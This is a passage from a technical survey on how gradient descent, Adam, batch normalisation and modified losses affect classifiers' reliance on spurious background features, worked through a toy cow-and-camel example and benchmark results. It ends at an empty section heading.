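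The max-margin classifier therefore relies more on the invariant feature than on the background, and it gets at least about 60% of new minority pictures right. The same argument works whenever there are fewer than about four noise dimensions per minority picture. The trained classifier got about 30% right, so it was far from the max-margin classifier.

The training loss, on the order of $10^{-9}$, suggests a possible cause. By the earlier bound on how fast the loss can fall, gradient flow on these inputs needs a time of at least about two million to reach that loss. With one step per epoch, that would take a learning rate of about 40, far too high for stable training on such data. An adaptive optimiser such as AdamW, which Puli and colleagues used for a regularised version of the experiment, could reach such a loss and could also favour a different classifier. The theorem is unaffected, but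 the experiment is weak evidence for it.

Puli and colleagues also use this kind of data to question how much a positive background weight matters. With d = 200, a trained linear classifier gave the background positive weight but had 100% test accuracy. Nagarajan and colleagues' theorem bounds the background weight without comparing it with the weight on the invariant feature, so it does not by itself predict accuracy below chance. Under Puli and colleagues' theorem, which does compare them, accuracy on new minority pictures is at most 50% when the ratio of background weight to invariant-feature weight is above 1. As a remedy, they propose a loss that favours equal margins on all pictures.

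### Does standard training find the invariant classifier?

In *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) studied a version of the four-point example with features that take the values 0 and 1. According to Puli and colleagues, Ahuja's group concluded that standard training learns only the invariant feature, and did so because their inputs had no noise dimensions.

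Ahuja and colleagues claim only that gradient descent favours the ideal classifier in some simple cases, such as their two-dimensional example, and that it converges to it very slowly. They add in a footnote that a max-margin classifier solves the problem in this example but not in general.

Their theorem on standard training is also pessimistic. It assumes that the invariant features separate the classes with a gap and take no new values at test time. Minimising the training error is then enough to generalise, even for a classifier that uses the spurious features, if every combination of invariant and spurious features at test time already occurs in training, but not if the spurious features can take new values. The theorem covers every classifier with the lowest possible training error, so it doesn't determine which one gradient descent selects.

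Their experiments also support this. One used a linear cow-and-camel task in which the animal features determine the label but are a hundred times smaller than the background features. After standard training on data from three environments, the classifier mislabelled 42% of test examples, while a classifier trained on data without the spurious correlation made no errors. This result does not show whether the max-margin classifier itself relies on the background or training had simply not converged, because such small animal features would slow learning either way.

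The two papers therefore disagree less than Puli and colleagues suggest, and when the invariant feature equals the label, there is an exact test for which outcome occurs. Consider a classifier without an intercept, and let γ be the largest value that the smallest margin can reach when the classifier uses only the other features, with weights of total length 1. Give the invariant feature weight $\cos\theta$ and the other features weights of length $\sin\theta$. The best possible smallest margin is then

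$$\cos\theta + \gamma\sin\theta.$$

If γ is positive, the smallest margin is largest at $\tan\theta = \gamma$, so the weights on the background and noise together have γ times the length of the invariant weight. If the background and noise together cannot separate the training set, giving them weight can only lower the smallest margin, so the best choice is θ = 0. The max-margin classifier is therefore invariant exactly when these features cannot separate the training set.

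In the four-point example, the background alone gets the minority wrong, so the limit is invariant. Noise dimensions can change this by letting the classifier memorise the minority. For large samples with a 10% minority, a standard calculation from high-dimensional geometry shows that background and noise can separate the training set once there are more than about 26 noise dimensions per 100 pictures. For 1,000 pictures the threshold is about 256, which lies between Puli and colleagues' successful run at d = 200 and their failed run at d = 300. Above the threshold, a classifier can fit the training set perfectly without the invariant feature. Just above it, however, γ is small, and the max-margin classifier still relies mostly on the invariant feature.

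Many weak background features can also make the max-margin classifier rely on the background, even without noise. Nagarajan and colleagues consider D background features of size 1 that are independent given the label, where each agrees with the label with probability above $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{c}{2}$. They prove that, with high probability, the vector of background weights is at least $c\sqrt{D}/2$ times as long as the invariant weight. Their printed condition on D is too weak, because the inequality used in the proof requires D to be at least $8\ln(m/\delta)/c^2$ for m training points and a failure probability of δ. With 1,000 pictures, a 1% chance of failure and features that agree with the label just over 60% of the time, D must be at least about 2,300. The combined background weight is then at least about 4.8 times the invariant weight.

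## Optimisers and step sizes that converge faster

When the max-margin classifier ignores the background, as in the four-point example, the remaining problem is that gradient descent approaches it slowly. With a fixed learning rate, much of the delay occurs because the steps shrink with the loss. In linear models, lengthening the late steps removes most of the delay. Batch normalisation and the Adam optimiser can also speed up training, but they may lead to a different classifier.

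### Dividing the gradient by the loss

*Normalised gradient descent* divides each gradient by the current loss:

$$w_{k+1} = w_k - \eta\,\frac{\nabla L(w_k)}{L(w_k)}.$$

In the four-point example with the exponential loss, the invariant weight grows at a rate equal to the loss, so dividing by the loss makes that rate exactly 1. Write s for time under the normalised flow. Starting from zero weights,

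$$w_{\text{inv}}(s) = s, \qquad \frac{dw_{\text{sp}}}{ds} = B\tanh\!\big(B\,(w_{\text{sp}}^* - w_{\text{sp}})\big),$$

where $w_{\text{sp}}^*$ is the ceiling on the background weight. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1 and is zero at zero, so the background weight stops moving at its ceiling, as before.

Dividing the gradient by a positive number changes how fast the weights move but not their path. The spurious part of the output approaches $\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and the spurious ratio is then that number divided by s. For B = 1, this gives the following times.

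| Majority share p | Target ratio | Ordinary time t | Normalised time s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.01 | 6.5 × 10⁸ | 20 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 98,000 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 8.6 × 10⁴⁷ | 110 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 4.8 × 10¹⁰ | 23 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 3 × 10¹⁰⁰ | 230 |

At a learning rate of 1, normalised gradient descent needs 110 steps to bring the ratio down to 0.01 for p = 0.9.

Such long steps are safe because the method is ordinary gradient descent on $\ln L$, whose gradient is $\nabla L/L$. The curvature of L shrinks along with L, so the steps can grow as the loss falls. The curvature of $\ln L$ never exceeds $R^2$, where R is the length of the longest input, so a constant step on $\ln L$ remains stable throughout training.

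When the ratio reaches 0.01 for p = 0.9, the loss is about 10⁻⁴⁸, which is too small for a 32-bit floating-point number, so dividing by it to compute the step would fail. A program can avoid this by subtracting the smallest margin from every margin before taking exponentials, because the step depends only on differences between margins.

The path is the same, so the classifier at any given loss is also the same. For p = 0.9, stopping when the loss reaches 0.01 still gives a ratio of 0.26, but sooner. The method reduces reliance on the background only if training continues long after the loss looks negligible.

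### Proved rates for linear models

Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that normalisation helps on every separable dataset. With the exponential loss and a learning rate of $1/\sqrt{k+1}$ at step k, the margin falls short of the largest possible value by at most order $\ln k/\sqrt{k}$, from any starting point. They also showed that with bounded learning rates, changing the tail of the loss within a broad family or adding layers to a linear network does not improve on a rate of $1/\ln k$.

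Ji and Telgarsky proved that the normalised steps need not shrink. Let γ be the largest possible margin per unit of weight length, and scale the inputs to length at most 1. With the exponential loss, zero starting weights and a constant normalised step η of at most 1, the shortfall after k steps is at most

$$\frac{\ln n + 1}{\gamma\,\eta\,k}$$

for n training examples. For data from a continuous distribution and η = 1, the error in direction is of order $\ln n/k$, compared with $\ln n/\ln k$ for a constant learning rate. Their margin guarantee for the logistic loss has the same 1/k form but begins only after $(256 \ln n)^2/\gamma^2$ steps. For a thousand examples and a margin of 0.1, that is about 300 million steps. The large constants probably reflect the proof more than the method, since the two losses are nearly identical at large margins.

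Some of these results concern the margin and others the direction. *Implicit bias of any algorithm* (Dohmatob, 2020) relates the two by showing that a unit weight vector u with margin $\gamma - \delta$ is at most $2\sqrt{\delta/\gamma}$ from the max-margin direction u*. The constant 2 can be reduced to $\sqrt{2}$ because $\gamma u^*$ is a weighted average of the label-multiplied inputs. This means $u \cdot u^*$ is at least $(\gamma - \delta)/\gamma$, and the squared distance is $2 - 2\,u \cdot u^*$. Nacson and colleagues' margin rate therefore guarantees a direction error of order at most $\sqrt{\ln k}/k^{1/4}$.

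### Rescaling the weights

Normalised gradient descent still leaves the background weight at its ceiling, so the ratio of the background weight to the invariant weight falls only because the invariant weight grows. Wang, Min and Wu (2023), in *Achieving Margin Maximization Exponentially Fast via Progressive Norm Rescaling*, proved that this limits how fast the method converges. Their toy dataset is, up to scale, the four-point example with p = 2/3. They show that normalised gradient descent gets stuck in a region centred on a spurious component of $\frac{1}{2}\ln 2$, which is the ceiling for that p.

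They also proved lower bounds for richer data. After $k$ steps, the direction error of gradient descent shrinks no faster than $1/\ln k$, and that of normalised gradient descent is still of order $1/k$ for infinitely many $k$. The theorem requires that the support vectors span the data, each has a positive coefficient, and their plain average is not the point $\gamma u^*$. In the four-point example, the last condition means that the groups are unequal in size.

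One remedy is to occasionally multiply all the weights by a constant. This leaves every prediction and the spurious ratio unchanged, but it raises the background weight above its ceiling, where the minority examples push it down more strongly than the majority examples push it up. The next few steps bring the background weight back down, while the invariant weight keeps its new size.

With B = 1, p = 0.9 and normalised steps with η = 1, ten steps from zero bring the weights to (10, 1.10), a ratio of 0.11. Doubling them gives (20, 2.20), and two more steps lead to (22, 1.11), a ratio of 0.05. Three more rounds, each a doubling followed by two steps, bring the ratio to 0.006 after 18 steps in total. Each round roughly halves the ratio.

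Wang and colleagues proved that the error in direction and the shortfall in margin can both fall exponentially in the number of steps. The theorem assumes a warm-up phase that finds a roughly correct direction before rescaling starts, and it establishes only that a suitable rescaling schedule exists. On small images of handwritten digits, which violate the spanning condition, the method still increased the margin faster than normalised gradient descent, but the weights had to grow more slowly than in the theorem, on a schedule the researchers tuned.

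| Method, on separable data | Shortfall in margin | Error in direction |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, constant learning rate | O(1/ln k) | O(1/ln k) |
| Normalised, steps shrinking as 1/√k | O(ln k/√k) | O(√(ln k)/k^¼) |
| Normalised, constant steps | O(1/k) | O(1/k) |
| Progressive rescaling | exponential in k | exponential in k |

Wang and colleagues also list momentum-based methods whose margin shortfall falls as $1/k^2$.

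### Large constant learning rates

A simpler option is to use ordinary gradient descent with a very large learning rate. Training then often enters the *edge of stability*, where the loss goes up and down but falls in the long run. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* shows that the direction error is still of order $1/\ln k$ in this regime, if the support vectors span the data and have positive coefficients. The weights perpendicular to the max-margin direction also converge to the same values at every learning rate. In the four-point example, the background weight therefore ends up at its usual ceiling, and late in training the benefit of a larger learning rate is still only proportional to the increase in the rate.

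The constants in the theorem can grow exponentially with the learning rate, and the four-point example shows that this can slow convergence severely. With the logistic loss, B = 1, p = 0.9 and a learning rate of 100, the first step from zero gives the weights (50, 40), with margins of 90 for the majority and 10 for the minority. The loss is then only 0.000005, but the ratio is 0.80, and the gradient is too small to change the ratio quickly. After a million steps the ratio is still 0.69, whereas a learning rate of 1 would bring it to 0.08. With the learning rate of 100, the minority margin takes nearly 10³⁸ steps to catch up with the majority's.

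A large learning rate at the start of training preserves the imbalance of the first step, while large steps late in training remove it. Normalised gradient descent avoids this problem because its early steps are ordinary in size.

With the exponential loss, a large constant learning rate can prevent convergence. The same paper proves this for the four-point example with equal groups and a background more than four times as strong as the shape. From certain starting points, the background weight changes sign at every step and the loss grows without limit, because each overshoot causes a larger one. The logistic loss prevents this growth because its slope is bounded. Normalising the exponential loss has a similar effect, because tanh never exceeds 1.

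### Batch normalisation

*Batch normalisation*, a common component of image networks, rescales the outputs of a layer according to their spread over the training examples. In a linear model with centred inputs, it divides the output by its root mean square and multiplies it by a trainable scale g:

$$f(x) = g\,\frac{w \cdot x}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_n (w \cdot x_n)^2}}.$$

Cao, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *The Implicit Bias of Batch Normalization in Linear Models*, proved that gradient descent on the logistic loss, applied to a linear model with batch normalization, converges to a *uniform-margin* classifier, which gives every training point the same margin. The average squared difference between margins falls at least as fast as $e^{-c\ln^2 t}$ for some positive constant $c$, which is faster than any power of $t$. The theorem requires a uniform-margin classifier to exist and the starting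 weights and learning rate to be small.

In the four-point example with equally many cows and camels, the inputs are centred, and the two margins are equal only when the background weight is zero. The limit is therefore invariant, and the model reaches it quickly for two reasons. First, multiplying w by a constant doesn't change the output, so the gradient is always perpendicular to w. Under gradient flow, the length of w stays constant and only g grows. Second, the majority loses its numerical advantage because the root mean square counts each picture exactly as the loss does. When the margins are equal, any small change in direction that raises the majority's margin lowers the minority's just enough to leave the loss unchanged, so the fixed gap between the two margins closes.

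Equal margins are not always possible or desirable. If both backgrounds contain easy animals of size 2 and hard ones of size 1, no linear classifier gives all of them the same margin, so the theorem doesn't apply. If the inputs have more dimensions than there are pictures, a uniform-margin classifier almost always exists, but it may use noise to equalise the margins.

Cao and colleagues also constructed a case in which batch normalisation prevents a classifier from using noise. They split each picture into several patches, each containing the true signal plus independent noise, and studied a simple convolutional model that applies the same weights to every patch. Batch normalisation equalises the margins of individual patches. Because there are at least twice as many patches as dimensions, only the true signal can equalise them, and the resulting classifier makes no test errors. The max-margin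 classifier, which only has to fit whole pictures, uses the noise and has a constant error rate.

### Sign updates and Adam

Adam, a very common optimiser for neural networks, divides a running average of each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. Without the averaging, and ignoring a small constant in the denominator, Adam moves every weight by the learning rate in the direction that lowers the loss, so the step depends only on the sign of the weight's gradient.

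In the four-point example, both gradients initially point toward larger weights, so these idealised sign updates increase both weights from zero at rate 1 and the spurious ratio is B. Under ordinary gradient descent the ratio starts at $B^2(2p-1)$, so sign updates begin with less reliance on the background only if $B(2p-1)$ exceeds 1. For B = 1 and p = 0.6, sign updates start at 1 instead of 0.2, because even a slight correlation makes the background weight grow at the full rate.

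The background weight then reaches its ceiling, where its gradient changes sign, and stays there apart from small oscillations. The invariant weight keeps growing linearly. With the exponential loss, the ratio from then on is

$$\frac{\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}{2s},$$

the same as under normalised gradient descent. For p = 0.9 it reaches 0.01 at s = 110, and its limit is zero, so the limiting classifier is still invariant.

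Practical versions of Adam do not sustain this rate, because the gradients eventually become smaller than the constant in the denominator, usually 10⁻⁸. In the four-point example, this happens when the invariant weight is around 18 and the ratio is about 0.06. Adam then behaves like gradient descent with momentum and a very large learning rate, and progress becomes logarithmic again.

If the constant is zero, Adam also generally has a different limit. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 proof by Zhang and colleagues that Adam on linear logistic regression maximizes the margin relative to the largest single weight rather than the length of the weight vector. In the four-point example, maximizing either margin gives (1, 0).

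### Adam against gradient descent on benchmarks

Vasudeva and colleagues compared Adam with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on six benchmarks with spurious correlations. SGD computes each gradient on a small batch of examples. Adam had higher accuracy on the worst group in all four of the standard benchmarks: Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI (classifying the logical relation between two sentences) and CivilComments (detecting toxic comments).

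The fifth benchmark, Dominoes, places a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or truck. The photograph determines the label, and the digit matches the label 95% of the time. The sixth uses strings of binary features, where a simple rule predicts the label less reliably than a complicated one. Another experiment added a coloured patch to images of digits and swapped the colours at test time.

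| Measure | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Dominoes, worst-group accuracy | 0.8% | 14.2% |
| Dominoes, worst group with the digit blacked out | 1.7% | 20.6% |
| Dominoes, worst group after retraining the last layer on balanced data | 71.0% | 84.7% |
| Binary features, test accuracy | 89.6% | 97.9% |
| Coloured patch, accuracy with colours swapped | 66.6% | 86% |

The networks trained with Adam still misclassified most examples in the worst group in Dominoes. The third row measures how much useful information the network had learned about the photograph, whether or not its original last layer used that information. The relative gap between the optimisers is much smaller on this measure.

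Vasudeva and colleagues attribute the results to Adam's resistance to simplicity bias. Under gradient descent, a feature with a slightly larger gradient can grow first and keep the others from being learned. Adam takes steps of similar size for weights with small and large gradients, so the network also learns harder features. They proved a version of this for two-layer networks classifying points in the plane, where one class forms a single cluster and the other forms two. Under gradient flow, every hidden unit aligns with the first coordinate, and the boundary is a straight line. Under sign updates, the units spread over three directions, which gives a bent boundary closer to the best possible one.

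This mechanism differs from the faster convergence in the four-point example. The theorem assumes unlimited data and a linear loss, whose slope never shrinks, so its result does not depend on vanishing gradients, and neither of its two coordinates is spurious. In the coloured-patch experiment, both optimisers trained until the loss reached 0.005. At that loss in the four-point example with B = 1 and p = 0.9, sign updates and gradient descent have almost the same ratio, about 0.23, so faster convergence alone would not predict a 19-point difference in accuracy. The benchmarks are therefore good evidence that the choice of optimiser matters, but weak evidence that Adam helps by shortening the delay.

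Adam's advantage may not hold in general. Vasudeva and colleagues note that a preference for simple features can improve accuracy on data like the training data. They also cite a 2023 study by Zou and colleagues in which convolutional networks trained on an image-like dataset generalised better with gradient descent than with Adam.

### When a faster optimiser doesn't help

Faster convergence helps only if the limit is invariant. With the earlier points (1, 1) and (2, −1) and groups of equal size, longer training makes the classifier less invariant. Normalised gradient flow gets as far in about 8 units of its own time as ordinary gradient flow does by t = 1,000,000. On such data, the usual slowness of gradient descent limits the loss of invariance, and a faster optimiser makes that loss happen sooner.

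The choice of method can also change the limit. For the earlier majority point (1, B) and an easier minority point (a, −B), with a > 1, the limiting ratios are as follows.

| Method | Limiting ratio | B = 0.1, a = 3 | B = 2, a = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, normalised or not | smaller of B² and (a − 1)/2 | 0.01 | 3 |
| Sign updates | smaller of B and (a − 1)/2 | 0.1 | 2 |
| Batch normalisation | (a − 1)/2 | 1 | 3 |

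Gradient descent almost ignores a faint background, because using it would take a large weight and so lengthen the weight vector. Sign updates have no such bias against the background weight until it is as large as the invariant one. Batch normalisation equalises the margins whatever weights that takes, so it relies on a faint background as much as on the shape. When the background is strong, the order of reliance on the background partly reverses, and sign updates rely on it least.

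Wrong labels also limit the speedup. Suppose a training set has 1,000 correctly labelled majority pictures, 111 minority pictures and one cow on grass mislabelled "camel". With the logistic loss, the average loss can't fall below about 0.007. Dividing the step size by the loss therefore increases it by a factor of at most about 140, so late in training the direction again converges at a logarithmic rate.

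The case for very large steps in neural networks rests mostly on experiments. A network's output is not linear in its weights, so nothing guarantees that the curvature of $\ln L$ stays bounded, and a step that is safe in a linear model may overshoot badly. Ji and Telgarsky say it is unclear whether their step sizes carry over to deep learning. Nacson and colleagues found that normalised gradient descent lowered test error from 1.91% to 1.4% for a two-layer network on handwritten digits, and from 9.90% to 6.93% for a 28-layer network on CIFAR-10 images. But SGD with momentum and weight decay, which pulls the weights toward zero, reached 4.45% on CIFAR-10. None of these tests included a deliberately spurious feature, so they measure ordinary accuracy rather than reliance on the background.

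## Changing the loss, the example weights or the batches

A faster optimiser does not change the training objective, so the majority still pushes the background weight toward the same ceiling. Changing the objective can remove that push. In the four-point example, several simple changes bring the spurious ratio close to zero within an ordinary training run. On other data, some of these changes do not affect the max-margin limit, and others lead to a different limit that also uses the background.

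### Equal weights for unequal groups

If the training set records which pictures belong to the minority, one can multiply their losses by a constant so that both groups count equally. In the four-point example the loss becomes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\ell(w_{\text{inv}} + B w_{\text{sp}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\ell(w_{\text{inv}} - B w_{\text{sp}}).$$

When the background weight is zero, the two groups' gradients for it are equal and opposite, so they cancel. Gradient descent from zero weights therefore never changes it, whatever the size of B, and the spurious ratio is zero throughout training.

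Equal weights also help a classifier that has already learned the correlation. Suppose gradient flow on the exponential loss, with B = 1 and p = 0.9, runs until t = 1,000, when the ratio is 0.17. If both groups have equal weight from then on, $e^{m_+}$ and $e^{m_-}$ grow at the same rate, so the gap between the margins closes. The ratio falls to 0.06 after another 1,000 units of time and to 0.008 after 10,000.

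Reweighting works on the four-point example because that example has only statistical skew. Like copying pictures, reweighting changes the path of gradient descent but not the max-margin direction, so it cannot correct geometric skew. Puli and colleagues make the same point about their noisy dataset and credit the point to Sagawa and colleagues and to Rosset and colleagues.

For the earlier points (1, 1) and (2, −1), where the minority animals are easier, the background weight stays at zero only if the minority's total example weight is $e^{w_{\text{inv}}}$ times the majority's. That factor is about 22,000 when the invariant weight reaches 10, and it keeps growing, so no fixed example weights can keep the background weight at zero.

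A loss with a heavier tail would respond differently. If the loss falls as $1/m^2$ at large margins, a point with twice the margin always has one eighth the gradient. Fixed weights of 8 to 1 in favour of the minority then make the limit invariant. Without reweighting, however, such a loss makes statistical skew permanent. In the four-point example with B = 1 and p = 0.9, the ratio settles at 0.27.

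Group labels are often missing, so some methods try to infer them. Just Train Twice (JTT; Liu et al., 2021) trains one classifier, gives extra weight to the pictures it misclassifies, and trains a second classifier. In the four-point example with B = 1, gradient flow never misclassifies a minority picture, so JTT would find nothing to reweight. With B = 2 and p = 0.9, it would find the minority only if the first classifier's training stopped before t = 3.1. Increasing the minority's weight by a factor of 9 then balances the groups, while a factor of 20 makes the minority dominate and gives the background weight the wrong sign. JTT usually still depends on group labels, because people choose the stopping time and the factor using a validation set that has them.

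### Dropping majority pictures

*Subsampling* discards majority pictures until the groups are the same size. In the four-point example this has the same effect as equal weights. In richer data it can also change the max-margin limit, because it may discard the pictures that determine the boundary.

In the earlier training set of 990 majority and 10 minority pictures, one animal in ten is hard to recognise by shape, and the limit has a 35% chance of using the background. If we keep only 10 random majority pictures, the limit uses the background when exactly one of the two groups contains a hard animal. There is a 23% chance that only the majority group does, which gives a ratio of +1/2, and the same chance that only the minority group does, which gives −1/2. Subsampling therefore removes the average tilt toward the training correlation but raises the chance of a non-invariant limit from 35%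 to 45%.

Dropping majority pictures to balance the groups also discards information about the animals. Puli and colleagues warn that classifiers overfit more easily on the smaller dataset, and the overfitting can be severe on their noisy dataset. With 900 majority pictures, 100 minority pictures, 10,000 noise dimensions and B = 10, the max-margin classifier gets almost every new minority picture wrong. If we keep only 100 pictures from each group and again treat the noise vectors as perpendicular, the max-margin classifier gives the background no weight. But it fits the training set almost entirely by memorising noise, and labels only about 56% of new pictures correctly in each group.

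On real data, discarding examples to balance the groups can help. Puli and colleagues cut CelebA, the hair-colour dataset, to about 5,000 pictures with equal group sizes. With one of their modified losses, a network trained on this subset reached 89% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 79% when trained on the full dataset. They started from a network already trained on a large image collection, which probably reduced the harm from having fewer pictures.

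### The squared loss and weight decay

The squared loss is minimized when every point has a margin of exactly 1, so it brings the background weight in the four-point example back to zero. For B = 1 and half the squared error, the gap between the margins eventually shrinks like $e^{-2(1-p)t}$. The spurious ratio reaches 0.01 near t = 20 for p = 0.9 and near t = 196 for p = 0.99. The time to reach a target ratio is inversely proportional to the size of the minority and grows only logarithmically as the target shrinks.

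The squared loss has the drawback of also penalising margins above 1. Suppose half the animals in each group have $x_{\text{inv}}$ of size 1 and half have size 2, with p = 0.9. Both groups are equally hard, so the max-margin classifier ignores the background. The squared loss, however, gives the weights (0.51, 0.19), a ratio of 0.37 for the hard animals. This is because no single invariant weight gives both kinds of animal a margin of 1. The best compromise leaves the average margin below 1, and using the background raises it for the majority. Although the squared loss converges quickly here, only the slower exponential loss leads to an invariant classifier.

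*Weight decay* adds $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ to the loss, which also keeps the weights finite. With the exponential loss and B = 1, setting both gradients to zero gives

$$\frac{w_{\text{sp}}}{w_{\text{inv}}} = \tanh\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\tfrac{p}{1-p} - w_{\text{sp}}\right).$$

With weight decay, the background weight ends up below its usual ceiling and the ratio levels off above zero. For p = 0.9, the final ratio is 0.43 when λ is 0.1, 0.19 when λ is 0.001 and 0.09 when λ is one millionth. Without weight decay, the ratio reaches 0.19 at about t = 560 and keeps falling.

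For other values of B, very strong weight decay pushes the ratio toward $B^2(2p-1)$, its value after the first step of gradient descent. A large background feature needs only a small weight, so a penalty on the weights favours it. Puli and colleagues found a similar pattern on their noisy dataset with B = 10 and 800 dimensions. A penalty coefficient of $10^{-8}$ raised test accuracy to about 50%. Smaller coefficients made little difference, and larger ones gave lower accuracy than no penalty.

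In neural networks, weight decay interacts with the learning rate. On CelebA, changing these two settings moved worst-group accuracy under the ordinary loss by more than 20 percentage points. Puli and colleagues suggest that large values of both make training too unstable for the margins to grow apart. In their best run, the average loss was about 0.4 in both the majority and minority groups. But they show loss curves for only two runs, so this explanation is tentative.

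### Penalising variation in the output

Another option is to penalise the background's influence on the output directly. Among the cow pictures in the four-point example, only the background varies, so the variance of the output within a class is

$$4p(1-p)\,B^2 w_{\text{sp}}^2.$$

Adding ν times this variance to the loss restrains the background weight and leaves the invariant weight free to grow. With the exponential loss and B = 1, the majority's push on the background weight eventually shrinks like 1/t. Setting it equal to the penalty's pull gives

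$$w_{\text{sp}} \approx \frac{2p-1}{8\nu p(1-p)\,t}.$$

The background weight itself now falls as 1/t. For p = 0.9 and ν = 1, the ratio reaches 0.01 at about t = 34. A smaller minority weakens the penalty because the background then varies less within each class. At p = 0.99, the constant in front of 1/t is eleven times as large as at p = 0.9.

Ahuja and colleagues proved a speed-up for a related penalty, on the total variance of the output across both classes. They based it on the *information bottleneck*, the principle that a model should keep as little information about the input as it needs to predict the label. Variance serves as a stand-in for information because it limits the output's entropy. For B = 1, the penalised exponential loss under gradient flow gives

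$$\frac{dm_+}{dt} = 2p\left(e^{-m_+} - 2\gamma m_+\right), \qquad \frac{dm_-}{dt} = 2(1-p)\left(e^{-m_-} - 2\gamma m_-\right),$$

where γ is the strength of the penalty. Both margins stop at the same value $m^*$, the solution of $m^* e^{m^*} = 1/(2\gamma)$, so the background weight goes to zero. According to their theorem, the spurious ratio is at most ε by the time

$$t = \frac{m^*}{2(1-p)\,\epsilon}.$$

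In their example, with p = 0.9, γ = 0.58 and ε = 0.001, this is about t = 2,600. Without the penalty, the ratio at that time is at least 0.09 by their lower bound and 0.15 by the exact solution. The penalised flow is much faster than the theorem suggests. Near $m^*$ the gap between the margins shrinks exponentially, and in a numerical solution it reaches 0.001 at about t = 17.

The theorem fails when γ is very small, because its proof drops a factor of $e^{-m^*} + 2\gamma$. For γ = $10^{-6}$ and p = 0.9, it gives a ratio of 0.1 by about t = 540, but the penalty has had hardly any effect by then and the actual ratio is 0.19. With a penalty as strong as γ = 0.58, both margins stop at 0.52, so the predictions are correct but never confident.

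The table compares these changes for B = 1 and p = 0.9, starting from zero weights.

| Objective | Final invariant weight | Time to a ratio of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential loss | unlimited | 8.6 × 10⁴⁷ |
| Exponential loss, equal group weights | unlimited | zero throughout |
| Squared loss | 1 | 20 |
| Exponential loss, weight decay λ = 0.001 | 4.8 | never (settles at 0.19) |
| Exponential loss, within-class variance, ν = 1 | unlimited | 34 |
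| Exponential loss, total variance, γ = 0.58 | 0.52 | 11 |

Ahuja and colleagues also tested the total-variance penalty on the linear cow-and-camel task where standard training mislabelled 42% of test examples. The penalty reduced the error to zero. On another task, whose invariant features only partly determine the label, the error stayed near 49%. This fits their theory, which in such cases also requires a penalty that compares several training environments.

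### Losses that favour equal margins

Puli and colleagues propose aiming for equal margins on all training pictures. They prove that in their noisy dataset, with probability 1, any linear classifier with the same positive margin on every training picture uses only the invariant feature. The theorem requires more pictures than input dimensions, and pictures from both groups. Each picture's margin gives one equation, so there are more equations than weights. A classifier that uses only the invariant feature satisfies all of them, and with random noise there is almost surely no other solution.

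They designed four *margin-control* losses to reach such classifiers by gradient descent. Each loss falls as the margin rises to a preferred value, and increases beyond it. Below, m is the margin, $\ell_{\log}$ is the logistic loss and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$.

| Name | Loss on one picture |
|---|---|
| σ-damp | $\ell_{\log}\big(m\,(1 - \sigma(m/T))\big)$ |
| σ-stitch | $\ell_{\log}(m)$ up to m = u, then $\ell_{\log}(2u - m)$ |
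| marg-log | $\ell_{\log}(m) + \lambda\ln(1 + m^2)$ |
| spectral decoupling | $\ell_{\log}(m) + \lambda m^2$ |

The constants T, u and λ set the preferred margin. For σ-damp it is 1.278T. (Puli and colleagues print 0.278T, which is the largest value that the expression inside $\ell_{\log}$ can take.)

On the noisy dataset with 1,000 pictures and 300 dimensions, ordinary training stayed below 40% test accuracy, while training with each of the four losses reached or nearly reached 100% within 5,000 epochs. All four also reached 100% with a two-layer network on 3,000 pictures with 100 dimensions.

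The guarantee no longer holds when there are many more dimensions than pictures, because the classifier can then use noise to equalise the margins. In the earlier example with 1,000 pictures and 10,000 noise dimensions, the max-margin classifier gives every training picture a margin of 1, yet it fails on new minority pictures. Gradient descent from zero weights can only reach weights that are combinations of the training inputs, and only one direction among these gives equal margins. Spectral decoupling would therefore lead to the same classifier.

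Animals that vary in difficulty cause the same problem here as under the squared loss. No invariant weight gives all of them the preferred margin. At the best compromise, if the majority is larger than the minority, using the background a little lowers the loss because it helps the majority.

Benchmarks are needed to show how the losses perform on real data, because the theorem and the four-point example don't settle that. Puli and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, comparing their losses with ordinary training, JTT and Correct-n-Contrast (CNC). CNC also guesses the groups with a first model, then trains a second model to give similar representations to pictures that share a label but come from different guessed groups. The table gives mean worst-group accuracy in percent over two runs. In each cell, the first number is for settings chosen using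 group labels in the validation set, and the second is for settings chosen using only class labels.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 70.8 / 69.1 | 72.8 / 57.5 | 60.1 / 60.7 |
| JTT | 71.7 / 71.7 | 75.2 / 53.3 | 69.9 / 53.4 |
| CNC | 68.0 / 60.0 | 81.1 / 67.8 | 68.8 / 61.4 |
| σ-damp | 78.6 / 74.8 | 79.4 / 70.8 | 69.6 / 65.6 |
| σ-stitch | 75.9 / 74.5 | 81.1 / 76.7 | 67.8 / 66.0 |
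| marg-log | 78.2 / 77.9 | 82.8 / 74.2 | 68.4 / 66.8 |
| Spectral decoupling | 80.5 / 78.7 | 81.4 / 70.3 | 69.9 / 67.8 |

When group labels are available for validation, the margin-control losses beat ordinary training on every dataset but only roughly match the better of the two-stage methods on CelebA and CivilComments. Their advantage is clearest without group labels, when JTT does worse than ordinary training on two of the three datasets. They also train faster, taking about 20 minutes per epoch on CelebA, compared with 80 for JTT and 180 for CNC.

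Part of the gain over ordinary training may come from correcting class imbalance rather than from equal margins. In all three datasets, one class makes up more than 75% of the examples, so Puli and colleagues gave each class its own constants, but ordinary training had no such adjustment. The uniform-margin theorem also does not cover these networks, because they have far more weights than training examples.

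### Why spectral decoupling works

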